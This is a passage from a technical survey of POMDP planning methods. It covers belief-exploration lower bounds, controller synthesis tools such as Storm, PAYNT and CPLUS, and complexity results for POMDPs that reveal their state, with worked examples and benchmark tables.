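The smallest clip does not always give the best bound. In the example of the doors with a trap and a single attempt, the belief (0.6, 0.4) has a true value of 0.6. Clipping it to (1/2, 1/2) removes 0.2 and gives a bound of 0.8 × ½ = 0.4. Clipping it to (1, 0) removes 0.4 but gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which is exact. The program selects a clip only by how much probability it moves, regardless of the destination's value. A cut-off at the same belief, with "open the left door" as the known policy, also gives 0.6, so it makes sense to allow both clipping and cut-offs and keep the better bound.

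### The algorithm

With both techniques, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute the state values $v_\sigma$ of one or more simple policies. For clipping, also compute the worst-case values $w$ by solving the fully observable MDP for the lowest reward.
2. Start from the initial belief and explore outwards. For each action and observation, calculate the next belief with Bayes' rule and add it unless it is already there.
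3. Once the allowed number of beliefs has been reached, give every remaining belief a cut-off transition to a final state, which pays the credit from $\sigma$.
4. Where clipping is switched on, look for a small clip to a candidate belief. Add an action that leads to the candidate with probability $1-\Delta$ and otherwise ends the run with the worst-case reward.
5. Solve the finite MDP with an ordinary model checker. Its value at the initial belief is the lower bound.

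If the bound is too low, the tool can raise the limit in step 3 and repeat the calculation. Storm can compute the policies for step 1 itself or take them from elsewhere.

The solution also yields a finite-state controller whose memory states are the explored beliefs. After a cut-off, the controller follows $\sigma$. After a clip, it continues as if the candidate belief were its current belief. If the solution uses clips, the controller may perform better than the bound, because the removed states may have better values than those used in the bound.

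### What the experiments settled

Bork, Katoen and Quatmann tested the technique on benchmark models for which a belief grid gives the matching upper bounds. Three of the resulting intervals are below, with example thresholds. Each interval is enough to decide whether some policy exceeds the thresholds listed with it.

| Model | Lower and upper bound | "Yes" for | "No" for | Still open for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
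| Refuel-06, highest probability | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Drone 4-1, highest probability | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Network, highest reward | 537 to 558 | 530 | 560 | 550 |

For Refuel and the network, the gap is at most 4% of the upper bound, narrow enough for most practical requirements. The gap for the drone is wider, so a designer who needs a success probability of 0.75 has a policy that achieves it, but one who needs 0.9 cannot tell from the bounds whether such a policy exists.

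Either bound of such an interval may be loose. In the 2020 tests, one drone model had 1,226 states, and another method had found a policy for it that succeeds with probability 0.84. If Drone 4-1 is that model, the true value lies between 0.84 and 0.94, and the 2022 lower bound was at least 0.05 too low. For a Refuel model with 208 states, refining the grid in 2020 had lowered the upper bound to 0.67. If that model is Refuel-06, its lower bound was already correct to two decimals, and only the upper bound was loose.

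Clipping improved the bounds on some models and timed out on others. A cut-off needs one weighted average per belief, whereas clipping needs an integer program, whose solving time can grow quickly with the number of candidates. Clipping is therefore worth trying when plain exploration has stopped making progress, but it is a poor choice when a larger exploration is still feasible.

In the 2023 tool comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, cut-offs were tested on the Refuel model for which finer grids exhausted Storm's memory. The lower bound improved most while the explored part was still small. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of beliefs, and beyond a certain size further exploration did not improve the bound. A bound that stalls like this may already be optimal, or it may improve only with much deeper exploration, and the lower bound alone is not enough to tell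 which.

Ho and colleagues make this objection to under-approximations in general. They also criticise the 2022 method for relying on good policies computed in advance and for exploring beliefs breadth-first, which covers large regions that no good policy visits. But the objection about closeness doesn't apply when a belief grid gives a separate upper bound that is tight, as it does for Refuel-06.

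### Minimisation and the cut-off policy

A poor cut-off policy does more harm when the aim is to minimise cost, because its cost has no upper limit. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the agent must reach a target in as few steps as possible. The optimal policy repeats one action and takes four steps on average. Infinitely many beliefs are reachable, so Storm has to cut off its exploration. It explored 1,000 beliefs, chose actions at random after the cut-off, and found a policy that takes about 4.1 steps on average.

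That settles a threshold of 4.5 but not one of 4.05. The policy that Storm missed needs no memory, and a search through small controllers finds it in under a second. If Storm uses a controller at the cut-offs, exploring a few beliefs is enough, even if the controller is not optimal. On a much harder model, such a search found a controller with a value of 8,223 steps, which helped Storm improve its bound from 18,870 to 6,471.

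### Goals that never end

Some tasks have no final goal state. For example, a patrolling robot may have to visit a charging station again and again while never entering a forbidden area. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such requirements on infinite runs. Under partial observability, they are harder than reaching a goal because no algorithm can decide whether some policy has a positive chance of visiting a state again and again forever. Almost-sure success remains decidable and, as with reaching a goal, depends only on the belief support.

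Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, build a lower bound on this fact. They run the POMDP alongside an automaton that tracks progress towards the requirement, and look for winning supports, from which some policy succeeds almost surely. At belief $b$, the agent can pick one winning support, follow its policy and ignore the other states. It then succeeds with probability at least

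$$\max_{\Theta}\; b(\Theta),$$

where $\Theta$ ranges over the winning supports contained in the support of $b$, and $b(\Theta)$ is the probability that $b$ gives to the states in $\Theta$. In the terms of the 2022 paper, this is a clip. The agent removes everything outside $\Theta$, the remaining belief has value 1, and the removed part counts as failure.

The agent cannot add up the probabilities of different winning supports. In one of the paper's examples, one winning support requires action $a$ and another requires action $c$. If the belief gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the bound is 0.5, because no single policy wins from both. Adding them to get 0.9 would assume that the agent gets a hint about which support contains the true state, which is the same mistake that interpolation makes.

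In another example, the initial belief assigns a probability of only 0.1 to a winning support, and one more action before committing raises this to 0.73. Because exploring further can help this much, the planner has to compare stopping with continuing at every belief. It does this by simulating runs, a standard approach for POMDPs too large to explore in full.

In a small test, the robot had to keep visiting either of two states forever while avoiding two others. An earlier method, which rewarded the robot as if it could see the state, gave a success probability of 1, but its policy never succeeded. The new method found a sequence of five actions that leads to the only winning support with probability 0.8, and it guarantees a success probability of at least 0.8.

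On larger problems, some bounds are useful and others are close to trivial. For a robot that must keep returning to a goal on a grid while avoiding traps, Zhou and colleagues report lower bounds of 0.53 on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, 0.31 on 100 by 100 and 0.06 on 120 by 120. The combined model for the largest grid has 28,800 states. These figures come from simulation, so unlike Storm's bounds they carry some sampling error. They also have no matching upper bounds, so a low figure may reflect either a hard task or a search that stopped too soon.

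For one task, the results show that incomplete search lowered the reported value. Reaching the goal once while avoiding traps is easier than returning to it forever, because every run that does the second also does the first. Yet on the 50 by 50 grid, the planner reported 0.33 for the easier task and 0.53 for the harder one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the automaton, which has three states for the easier task and two for the harder one. The combined model is therefore larger for the easier task, and the same number of simulations covers less of it. On the largest grid, the planner reported 0.00 for the easier task, which is a valid lower bound but cannot show that any positive threshold is met.

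## Searching for policies with little memory, 2012 to 2026

Exploring beliefs produces a controller with one memory state for each explored belief, so it can have thousands of memory states. Another approach is to choose the amount of memory first and search for the best policy within that limit.

A finite-state controller has memory states called nodes. In node $n$, on observation $o$, the controller takes action $\gamma(n,o)$ and moves to node $\delta(n,o)$. A randomised controller draws the action and the next node from fixed probabilities instead.

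A controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain on pairs of a state and a node. If state $s$ produces observation $o$, a deterministic controller moves the chain from $(s,n)$ to $(s',\delta(n,o))$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,\gamma(n,o))$. Solving a system with one linear equation per pair gives the controller's exact value. For 1,000 states and five nodes, the system has 5,000 equations, which a computer can solve easily.

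### One bit of memory

In a variant of the two-door problem, the agent cannot look, and the goal stays where it is after a mistake. The correct door still costs 1 and the wrong door 5. The agent receives the same observation at every step until the run ends.

A deterministic controller without memory always opens the same door. That door is wrong half the time, so the controller's expected cost is infinite. A controller that picks a door by tossing a fair coin at every step has an expected cost of 6.

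One bit of memory is enough to avoid repeating a mistake. In node 0, the controller opens the left door and moves to node 1, where it opens the right door. With L and R for the position of the goal, the equations are

$$x_{L,0} = 1, \qquad x_{R,0} = 5 + x_{R,1}, \qquad x_{R,1} = 1.$$

The expected cost is therefore 1 if the goal is on the left and 6 if it is on the right, or 3.5 on average. No policy does better, because whichever door the agent chooses first is wrong half the time.

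### From controllers to polynomials

To test whether any controller of a given size meets a threshold, replace the entries in its tables with unknowns. A memoryless controller for the two doors has one unknown, the probability $p$ of opening the left door. It costs at most 5 if there is a $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that

$$x_L = p + (1-p)(5+x_L), \qquad x_R = (1-p) + p\,(5+x_R), \qquad \tfrac12(x_L+x_R) \le 5.$$

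Eliminating $x_L$ and $x_R$ leaves $2.5 \le 9p(1-p)$. The right-hand side never exceeds 2.25, so no memoryless controller costs 5 or less.

*Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) gives this translation for every POMDP and every number of nodes. Suppose a controller takes an action with probability $p$ and then stays in its current node with probability $q$, and the action leads to a certain state with probability 0.6. The chain then makes the combined move with probability $0.6\,p\,q$. States that look alike share unknowns such as $p$ and $q$, so the controller cannot use hidden information. Every valid choice of values for the unknowns gives a controller with the given number of nodes, and every such controller arises this way.

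The question is now whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Tarski's method can answer this for every such system, so the threshold problem is decidable once the number of nodes is fixed.

The problem is still hard. For deterministic controllers it is NP-complete, according to Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*. An algorithm can guess the tables and check them by solving the linear equations, but no known method avoids the guessing and is fast on all inputs. For randomised controllers and thresholds of the form "at least" or "at most", the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This class lies between NP and PSPACE and contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Junges,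 Katoen and colleagues (2020) proved this in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, and also proved that the problem is NP-hard for strict thresholds.

Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, had already found that randomisation adds a difficulty, even for a discounted agent that sees nothing and must use the same probabilities at every step. Here is a small case of their construction. A machine has one of two faults, with equal probability, and until the agent repairs it each step costs 1 with the first fault or 2 with the second. Each fault needs its own repair. If the agent tries the first repair with probability $a$ and the discount factor is 0.8, its expected cost is

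$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{0.2+0.8a} + \frac{2}{1-0.8a}\right).$$

The best choice is $a = (6\sqrt2-7)/4$, about 0.371. This number is irrational, so an algorithm cannot guess it as a fraction and check it. With more faults, comparing the least cost with a threshold amounts to deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number. Nobody had shown that this problem is in NP, so proving that the controller problem is in NP would have settled an old open question. Vlassis and colleagues showed that the controller problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE.

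### Why a limit on memory does not limit an attacker

Suppose the agent at the two doors is an intruder, and the system counts as secure if every intruder's expected cost of breaking in is more than 5. The inequality above proves this for all memoryless intruders, but an intruder with one bit of memory can break in at an expected cost of 3.5. A bound proved for small controllers therefore applies only to intruders with equally little memory.

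If any policy strictly exceeds a threshold, some policy with finite memory does too. For reaching a goal, this holds because the original policy already exceeds the threshold within finitely many steps. Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) state the corresponding theorem for avoiding a bad state.

Their proof has a gap, although the theorem is true. The proof assumes that any run staying safe forever almost surely reaches a belief from which some policy avoids the bad state with certainty. The machine with a possible hidden fault, from the discussion of safety, is a counterexample. The machine avoids a breakdown forever with probability ¾, but the agent's belief never rules out the fault. The method of Bertrand and colleagues closes the gap because it gives finite-memory policies whose risk is as close to the minimum as required.

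But no algorithm can compute, from the POMDP and the threshold, how many nodes are enough. If one could, solving the polynomial system for that number of nodes would decide the threshold problem, which is undecidable. A search through ever larger controllers can therefore confirm a "yes", but if it fails at one size, a larger controller may still succeed.

### Discarding controllers in bulk

There are too many controllers to test one at a time, even counting only deterministic ones. For a robot with four actions and three possible observations, there are 64 deterministic controllers with one node, 262,144 with two and about 281 trillion with four.

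PAYNT, the tool that Andriushchenko and colleagues extended to POMDPs in 2022, evaluates whole families of controllers together. A family lists the options allowed for each node and observation, where an option is an action and a next node. PAYNT then imagines an agent that sees the state and can pick a different option in each state, even in states that look alike. This gives an ordinary MDP on pairs of states and nodes. Its least cost is a lower bound on the cost of every controller in the family. There are three possible outcomes:

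- If the bound is no better than the best controller found so far, PAYNT discards the family.
- If the imagined agent makes the same choice in all states that look alike, its policy is a controller, and it is the best in the family.
- Otherwise, PAYNT picks a node and observation where the agent's choices conflict and splits the family there. Each conflicting option gets its own family, and the remaining options form a third.

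In the two-door example without looking, there are 16 deterministic controllers with two nodes. The imagined agent opens the correct door at once, at a cost of 1, but its choices in node 0 conflict. If PAYNT first fixes "open left and go to node 1" for that node, the bound rises to 3.5 and the choices no longer conflict, so PAYNT has found the controller described above. The mirror-image family, which starts with the right door, has the same bound, so it contains no better controller. The third family contains the options that stay in node 0. Its bound is 1 again, but when PAYNT splits it, both halves have infinite cost. PAYNT needs six calculations to cover all 16 controllers.

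The saving grows with the size of the family. In one example from *Search and Explore*, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that PAYNT covered about 20 billion candidates with 545 calculations. It found the best three-node controller after 105 calculations and used the rest to prove that no other three-node controller is better.

When a few entries in a controller's tables are enough to make it miss the threshold, PAYNT can also rule out every other controller that shares those entries. If a family contains no good controller, PAYNT adds memory only for the observation where conflicting choices seem to matter most. In a slippery maze, it added a memory node for one observation, then one for another, and in the third round found a controller that needs 7.17 steps on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that more memory cannot improve on this.

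Even a very small controller can do well. On Drone 4-1, PAYNT took two minutes to find a memoryless controller that succeeds with probability 0.87, whereas belief exploration had reached 0.79. On the rock-collecting model, however, PAYNT's best controller had a cost of 42, while Storm found the optimum of 20. That model has 1,645 observations, so the number of memoryless controllers alone is extremely large.

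### PAYNT and Storm together

The 2023 paper combined the two tools in a loop called SAYNT. By default, PAYNT searches for 60 seconds and passes its best controller to Storm. Storm then explores beliefs for 10 seconds, using that controller at the beliefs where it stops exploring, and passes the resulting policy back to PAYNT.

PAYNT first tries only the actions that Storm's policy takes after each observation, and tries the others later. It also counts these actions, because a deterministic controller needs three nodes to take three different actions after the same observation. In the example with 20 billion candidates, this guidance cut the number of calculations by a factor of ten, and PAYNT found the best controller after 23 calculations instead of 105.

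A controller's performance also depends on what information it uses to update its memory. In another small example, the best two-node controller needs 12 steps on average if it can use the next observation when it chooses its next node. Without that information, the best two-node controller needs 14 steps, and a controller must have at least four nodes to average 12. PAYNT ignores the next observation by default because this makes the search faster.

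Most of the evidence on these tools comes from their developers. The 2023 tool comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues used only three POMDP benchmarks. The table gives results from *Search and Explore*, with a 15-minute limit. Each size is the number of table entries needed to store the controller.

| Model | Storm alone | PAYNT alone | SAYNT, from beliefs (size) | SAYNT, from the search (size) |
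|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes+, fewest steps | 18,870 | 8,223 | 4,805 (8,100) | 6,591 (34) |
| Hallway, fewest steps | 12.55 | 15.54 | 12.55 (1,800) | 15.46 (86) |
| Query, highest reward | 420 | 502 | 511 (7,700) | 509 (26) |
| Tiger, highest reward | 50.4 | 7.9 | 50.4 (58) | 31.6 (48) |
| Refuel-20, highest probability | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.24 (1,500) | 0.20 (360) |

The Lanes+ result is optimal, because a separate lower bound is also 4,805. On Query, a controller with 26 entries did almost as well as one with 7,700, though this run gave PAYNT 90 seconds per round. For Hallway and Tiger, the combination did no better than Storm alone. The Refuel-20 result was probably far from optimal, because HSVI-RP reached 0.328 on a refuelling model of the same size.

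### Learning a small controller from a large one

A policy from belief exploration may be large only because Storm stores a separate entry for each belief. In *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compress such policies with a variant of L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton by asking questions about it.

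The learner keeps a table with a row for each observation history and a column for each possible continuation. It fills the cells by querying Storm's policy for its actions. Histories with identical rows become one node of the controller. The learner then compares the controller with Storm's policy, and if they differ on some history, it adds columns that separate the histories it had wrongly merged.

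Some cells have no definite answer. If a history cannot occur, the learner may fill in any action. If a history lies beyond Storm's cut-off, one heuristic picks randomly from the actions the controller takes elsewhere after the same observation, weighted by how often each appears. Another picks whichever action allows more nodes to merge.

More than 80% of the resulting controllers had fewer than ten nodes. In one case, the method reduced 4,517 belief states to 12 nodes. Filling in the gaps can also improve a policy. On a model designed to be hard for Storm, a single-node controller reduced the expected cost from 3,009 to 98. On Refuel-20, a three-node controller raised the success probability from 0.14 to 0.23.

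The gaps can also make a policy worse. On a model called Network, Storm's policy earned 160 and PAYNT's earned 280, while the two heuristics earned 158 and 77, which contradicts the paper's claim that its heuristics provably do at least as well as the baseline. On the tiger problem, every learned controller earned 20.4 and Storm's policy earned 50.4, even though one of the learned controllers should have been an exact copy of Storm's policy. Since each controller's value is easy to compute, a user can evaluate them all, including Storm's original, and keep the best.

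### Sampling, learning and checking, 2026

The method of 2024 needs a complete policy from Storm before it can start. In May 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues removed this requirement with CPLUS, which asks a planner for an action only when the learner needs one. The planner is DESPOT, which samples possible futures from the current history and chooses the action that looks best. It gives no guarantee for the policy as a whole, so Storm checks the finished controller. For a safety threshold $\alpha$, the steps are:

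1. Fill the learner's table by asking the planner what to do after each history, and build a controller from it.
2. Compute the controller's exact safety probability. If it exceeds $\alpha$, return the controller.
3. Otherwise, collect runs that end in a bad state until their combined probability is large enough to prove that the controller fails.
4. Look along these runs for a history after which the planner would have acted differently. Use it to extend the table, and go back to step 1. If there is none, report failure.

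On the twelve-cell grid where the robot must stay safe with probability above 0.7, the first controller always moves right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid. The first four moves all succeed with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, which alone exceeds the permitted risk of 0.3. The planner would have gone up after three moves instead. The extended table gives a four-node controller, which passes the check.

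A poor planner can prevent CPLUS from finding a controller, but it cannot make CPLUS return a wrong one. This matters because DESPOT discounts future rewards, by default with a factor of 0.95. CPLUS is guaranteed to find a controller if the planner's own policy meets the threshold with some margin, that policy needs only finite memory, and the discount factor is close enough to 1. Chakraborty and colleagues did not work out how close it had to be for their benchmarks.

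They compared CPLUS with Storm and PAYNT, giving each ten minutes. In the safety grids, a robot starts in a random safe cell and must avoid holes, but all safe cells look the same. In the card games, the agent draws cards to find out which one is missing from the deck or appears twice, and gets one guess. For a deck of three with one card missing, the best policy draws until it has seen two different cards and then names the third.

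| Task | Threshold | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety grid, 5 by 5 | 0.5 | 5 of 5 grids | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Safety grid, 10 by 10 | 0.5 | 2 of 5 grids | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Safety grid, 20 by 20 | 0.5 | 0 of 5 grids | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Hallway, 50 steps right, then down | 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | not found | 1.00 in 1 s |
| Cheese maze | 0.8 | 14 nodes, 8 s | 1 node, 0.01 s | 0.99 in 232 s |
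| Cards, 1 of 5 missing, with deadline | 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | not found | 0.85 in 8 s |
| Cards, 1 of 5 duplicated, with deadline | 0.5 | not found | not found | 0.51 in 93 s |
| Cards, 1 of 8 duplicated, no deadline | 0.2 | 68 nodes, 149 s | not found | 0.25 in 152 s |

The column for Storm gives the probability that its policy achieves. In the safety grids, this was 0 even after Storm had explored between 3 and 18 million beliefs. A safe run never ends, so some beliefs always remain unexplored, and Storm had no policy that was sure to keep the robot safe from those beliefs. The grids were easy to solve with one-node controllers, which PAYNT found in about a hundredth of a second. These controllers can only repeat one action forever, because every safe cell gives the same observation.

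PAYNT did worse on tasks that need many nodes, such as counting 50 steps, because the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of nodes. CPLUS could build these larger controllers, but it did poorly on models with many observations, because each observation adds a column and more rows to its table. CPLUS also requires a deadline for reaching the goal. A controller that meets the threshold by the deadline also meets it without one, but CPLUS may miss controllers that need longer.

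In the published results, at least one of Storm and PAYNT also solved each task that CPLUS solved. The advantages of CPLUS are that it solved tasks on which one of the other two failed and that its controllers are small. For the deck of eight with a duplicate, its controller has 68 nodes, compared with 9.2 million beliefs in Storm. CPLUS can also use Storm's policy instead of the planner. For the deck of five with a missing card, this reduced the controller from 118 nodes to 47 and the time from 45 seconds to 16.

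## Systems that sometimes reveal their state, 2025 and 2026

No method gives converging upper bounds for every POMDP, but such bounds exist for systems in which every step has some chance of showing the agent the exact state.

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) defined two classes of systems that reveal their state. A revelation is a moment when the agent's history leaves only one possible state, so its belief support has a single member.

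- A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, infinitely many revelations occur with probability 1.
- A POMDP is strongly revealing if every possible move to a new state can come with a signal that identifies that state.

Every strongly revealing POMDP is also weakly revealing, because each step has at least some fixed chance of revealing the state. The converse fails, since a system that restarts at random and signals each restart is weakly revealing even if the agent sees nothing in between.

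Checking the strong property takes polynomial time, since an algorithm only has to look at each transition. Checking the weak one is EXPTIME-complete, and systems that satisfy it can go a very long time between revelations. Belly and colleagues give an example with $n+2$ states in which no revelation is possible for roughly the first $2^n-1$ steps, or about a million steps with 22 states.

### Why the coin-flipping proofs fail

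The undecidability proofs depend on an agent that cannot see the results of the coin flips. In the Condon–Lipton automaton, a forged computation fails because the forger writes it without knowing which coins are still lucky. If each step revealed the automaton's state with probability ½, the forger would rarely write even 20 letters in a row without seeing the state, and could adapt the rest of the word to the flips so far.

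The effect is easy to calculate for the automaton behind the value-one problem. The action *check* leads from the start state C to L or R with equal probability, then accepts from L and rejects from R. The action *sim* eventually leads back to C. Without observations, the value is 1 only if the parameter $x$ exceeds ½.

Now let every step reveal the state with probability ½. The agent plays *check* from C. If it sees L, it plays *check* again and wins. Otherwise it plays *sim* until it sees L, where it plays *check*, or C, where it starts again. It never plays *check* in R, and each attempt from C succeeds with probability at least ¼, so it wins almost surely for every $x$ strictly between 0 and 1. The answer therefore no longer depends on $x$, which belief supports do not record.

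Weak revelation does not have this effect, because any PFA can be turned into a weakly revealing POMDP. In this POMDP, each letter sends the automaton back to its start with probability ½, and a signal announces the restart. Otherwise the automaton moves as before and the agent sees nothing. The construction also adds the "stop" action from the planning proof and makes its goal and trap visible. The agent can retry a word until it finishes without a restart. Because restarts do not depend on the state, "stop" then succeeds with the word's original acceptance probability. An algorithm that approximated the value of every weakly revealing POMDP would therefore approximate the value of every PFA, which is impossible.

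### Requirements on infinite runs

Belly and colleagues asked whether some policy almost surely meets requirements such as those of a patrolling robot. They give each state a whole-number priority, and a run succeeds if the highest priority it visits infinitely often is even. Giving a charging station priority 2 and all other states priority 1 requires the robot to keep returning to the station forever. Giving a forbidden area priority 1 and all other states priority 0 requires the robot to stop entering the area from some point on. For general POMDPs, no algorithm can decide whether some policy meets the forbidden-area requirement almost surely.

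The algorithm builds a finite MDP whose states are belief supports and gives each support the highest priority among its members. Without revelations, the result can be wrong. Suppose a machine breaks down at a random time and never recovers, the agent sees nothing, and the requirement is that the machine works infinitely often. The support {working, broken} recurs forever and contains a working state, so the algorithm returns "yes", although the machine almost surely breaks. With revelations, the agent would eventually see that the machine is broken.

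For strongly revealing POMDPs, the algorithm is correct for all priorities, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete. For weakly revealing POMDPs, the algorithm is correct if the priorities are 0, 1 and 2, but the problem is undecidable with priorities 1, 2 and 3, and an example in the paper shows why.

The agent plays rounds in which it can wait or commit. Each wait may trigger a visible restart. After $n$ waits without a restart, committing leads to a bad state (priority 3) with probability $1/2^n$ and otherwise to a good state (priority 2), and a new round begins. The agent must reach the good state infinitely often and the bad one only finitely often. It can do this by committing in round $n$ only after $n$ consecutive waits without a restart. The expected number of visits to the bad state is then ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so the agent almost surely visits it only finitely often.

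A finite-state controller cannot succeed, because it would have to commit after waits of bounded length and would keep failing at some minimum rate. The support algorithm also returns "no", since the support {good, bad} has priority 3. Replacing the waits with runs of an arbitrary PFA turns the question into the value-one problem.

Revealing the state does not restore decidability when there is an opponent. Belly and colleagues prove that in strongly revealing two-player games, no algorithm can decide whether a player can almost surely avoid bad states from some point on.

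### Approximating the best probability

*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, November 2025) showed that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal if the POMDP is strongly revealing. That paper and the later ones call this class simply "revealing", as does the rest of this section.

The proof concerns a slightly different task, in which the agent must reach a goal state and know that it is there. An ordinary goal problem can be converted to this task by making the goal permanent and adding an action that leads to a visible "success" state from the goal and to a visible "failure" state from anywhere else. An agent that waits long enough before using this action does almost as well as in the original problem.

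Requirements on infinite runs reduce to the same task, because their value is the highest probability of reaching a known state from which some policy succeeds almost surely. If a run has a positive chance of settling into a successful pattern, the agent can use revelations to repeat that pattern with certainty. It stays within the pattern's states until it learns which state it is in, then moves toward the next state it needs.

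This example, constructed for this text, has a revelation probability of ½.

> In the *doors with an alarm* example, the goal is behind the left or right door, each with probability ½, and the wrong door leads to a trap. Each look has a 0.1 probability of setting off an alarm, which also leads to the trap. If the alarm stays silent, the look shows the goal's position with probability ½ and otherwise shows nothing.

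Once the agent knows the position, it succeeds with certainty. If a look shows nothing, the agent is back where it began. Looking until the position appears therefore succeeds with probability

$$V = 0.9\,\big(\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12 V\big), \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{0.45}{0.55} = \frac{9}{11} \approx 0.82.$$

Guessing at once succeeds with probability ½, so looking is better.

Asadi and colleagues call an action reliable if it leaves the value unchanged on average. Looking is reliable at the start, and opening the correct door is reliable once the agent knows the position. Looking again at that point would lower the value from 1 to 0.9. Every belief has at least one reliable action, but an agent that plays only reliable actions may still wait forever if waiting does not lower the value. Choosing among reliable actions at random prevents this in a revealing POMDP. From every known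 state, some path of reliable actions leads either to the goal or to a state from which the goal cannot be reached, and the state can be revealed after each step.

Let $p$ be the smallest positive probability in the model, $|S|$ the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Within $|S|+2$ steps, the random policy reaches a known end of this kind with probability at least

$$q = p^2\Big(\frac{p}{|A|}\Big)^{|S|}.$$

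Repeating the argument for successive blocks of $|S|+2$ steps gives a deadline that costs the agent at most $\varepsilon$:

$$T = (|S|+2)\left\lceil \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln(1-q)} \right\rceil.$$

General POMDPs have no such computable deadline. The formula greatly overestimates the number of steps needed, though. For the doors with an alarm, $|S| = 4$, $|A| = 3$ and $p = 0.1$, so a tolerance of 0.01 gives a deadline of about 2.2 billion steps, but six are enough because up to five looks followed by a guess already succeed with probability 0.812.

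The problem with a deadline still involves too many beliefs, so the algorithm rounds each one to the nearest grid belief with the same support. A small change in a belief changes a fixed policy's success probability by no more than the sum of the changes. A grid of resolution

$$M = \left\lceil \frac{(T+1)\,|S|}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

keeps each rounding error below $\varepsilon/(T+1)$, and the errors over the whole run add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The older grid methods had no such limit, because hints could accumulate for as long as the agent cared to wait. Here the computed number is within $2\varepsilon$ of the value, so subtracting or adding $2\varepsilon$ gives a guaranteed lower or upper bound.

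With $|Z|$ signals, the running time is of order

$$\frac{T^{|S|}\,|S|^{|S|+1}\,|A|\,|Z|}{\varepsilon^{|S|-1}}.$$

This is exponential in the size of the model, whereas listing every history up to the deadline would take doubly exponential time. It is still far from practical. For the doors with an alarm, the grid has about $10^{35}$ beliefs, but the agent can reach only five of them. Asadi and colleagues leave practical use to future work.

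They also prove that a revealing POMDP always has an optimal policy. A value of 1 therefore means that some policy succeeds almost surely, and belief supports are enough to decide the value-one problem. For other thresholds, approximating the value still cannot establish that it exactly equals the threshold.

### Long-run average reward

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, September 2026) extended the result to long-run average reward, which no algorithm can approximate for general POMDPs. They assumed rewards between 0 and 1.

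The algorithm looks for regions of belief supports in which the agent can stay forever and can move from any support to any other. In a region that cannot be enlarged, the best average does not depend on the initial belief, because the agent can wait for a revelation and then move to whichever known state it prefers. The steps this takes do not affect the long-run average. The algorithm can therefore estimate each region's average from a problem with a long deadline.

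It then adds a "commit" action for each state that a signal can reveal. If the best average from that state within a region is 0.7, committing there leads to a goal with probability 0.7 and to a trap otherwise. The 2025 algorithm approximates the highest probability of reaching the goal in this new model, which equals the best long-run average in the original.

Exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a fixed error just below ½. The proof starts from the EXPTIME-complete problem of deciding whether an agent can avoid bad states with certainty. It modifies each step from a safe state so that one of three things happens with equal probability: the original move, the same move with the new state announced, or a visible restart. Safe states earn 1, and bad states are permanent and earn 0. If some policy avoids the bad states with certainty, the average is 1. Otherwise, every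 policy has at least some fixed probability of reaching a bad state after each restart, and restarts keep occurring, so the average is 0. An estimate with an error below ½ would distinguish the two cases, and it is proven that no polynomial-time algorithm can do that for an EXPTIME-complete problem.

### Deadlines remain hard

Revelation makes the problem approximable when there is no deadline, but it helps little when there is one. Bovy, Probine and colleagues proved in October 2026, in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, that the threshold problem with a deadline is still PSPACE-hard for revealing POMDPs, as it is for POMDPs in general.

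The proof adapts an older construction that turns a logical formula into a POMDP in which no reward is positive and some policy has an expected reward of 0 if and only if the formula is true. Bovy and colleagues add a revelation with probability ½ at every step. Over 50 steps, the agent sees no revelation with probability $2^{-50}$, about one in $10^{15}$. A policy with an expected reward of 0 must lose nothing even in that case, so it must also solve the original problem. Conversely, a policy that earns 0 in the original problem still earns 0 if it ignores the revelations. The proof depends on an exact threshold, because a mistake in such a rare case hardly changes the expected reward, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that approximates the value.

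The problem is NP-complete if the agent sees either the state or nothing at each step. This covers semi-observable MDPs, where the probability of seeing the state may depend on the state, and intermittently observable MDPs, where that probability is the same in every state. NP-hardness follows from the same argument, starting from systems without observations. The problem is in NP because an algorithm can guess a good policy as a table and check it in polynomial time. The table is small because the agent needs to know only which state it saw last, when it saw it, and what time it is now. With 20 states and 50 steps, that makes about 25,500 entries. In a general revealing POMDP, other signals arrive between revelations, so the number of histories can again grow exponentially.

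### Several possible environments

Bovy and colleagues also consider an agent that faces one of several POMDPs without knowing which one. The POMDPs share the same states, actions and observations, and a policy is judged by its expected reward in the worst of them. Fijalkow and colleagues note that if the probability of each environment is known, the model is an ordinary POMDP in which a hidden part of the state never changes.

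The table gives the complexity of the threshold problem with a deadline. In the last column, the environments differ only in how likely each observation is.

| What the agent sees | One environment | Worst of several | Worst of several, only observation probabilities differ |
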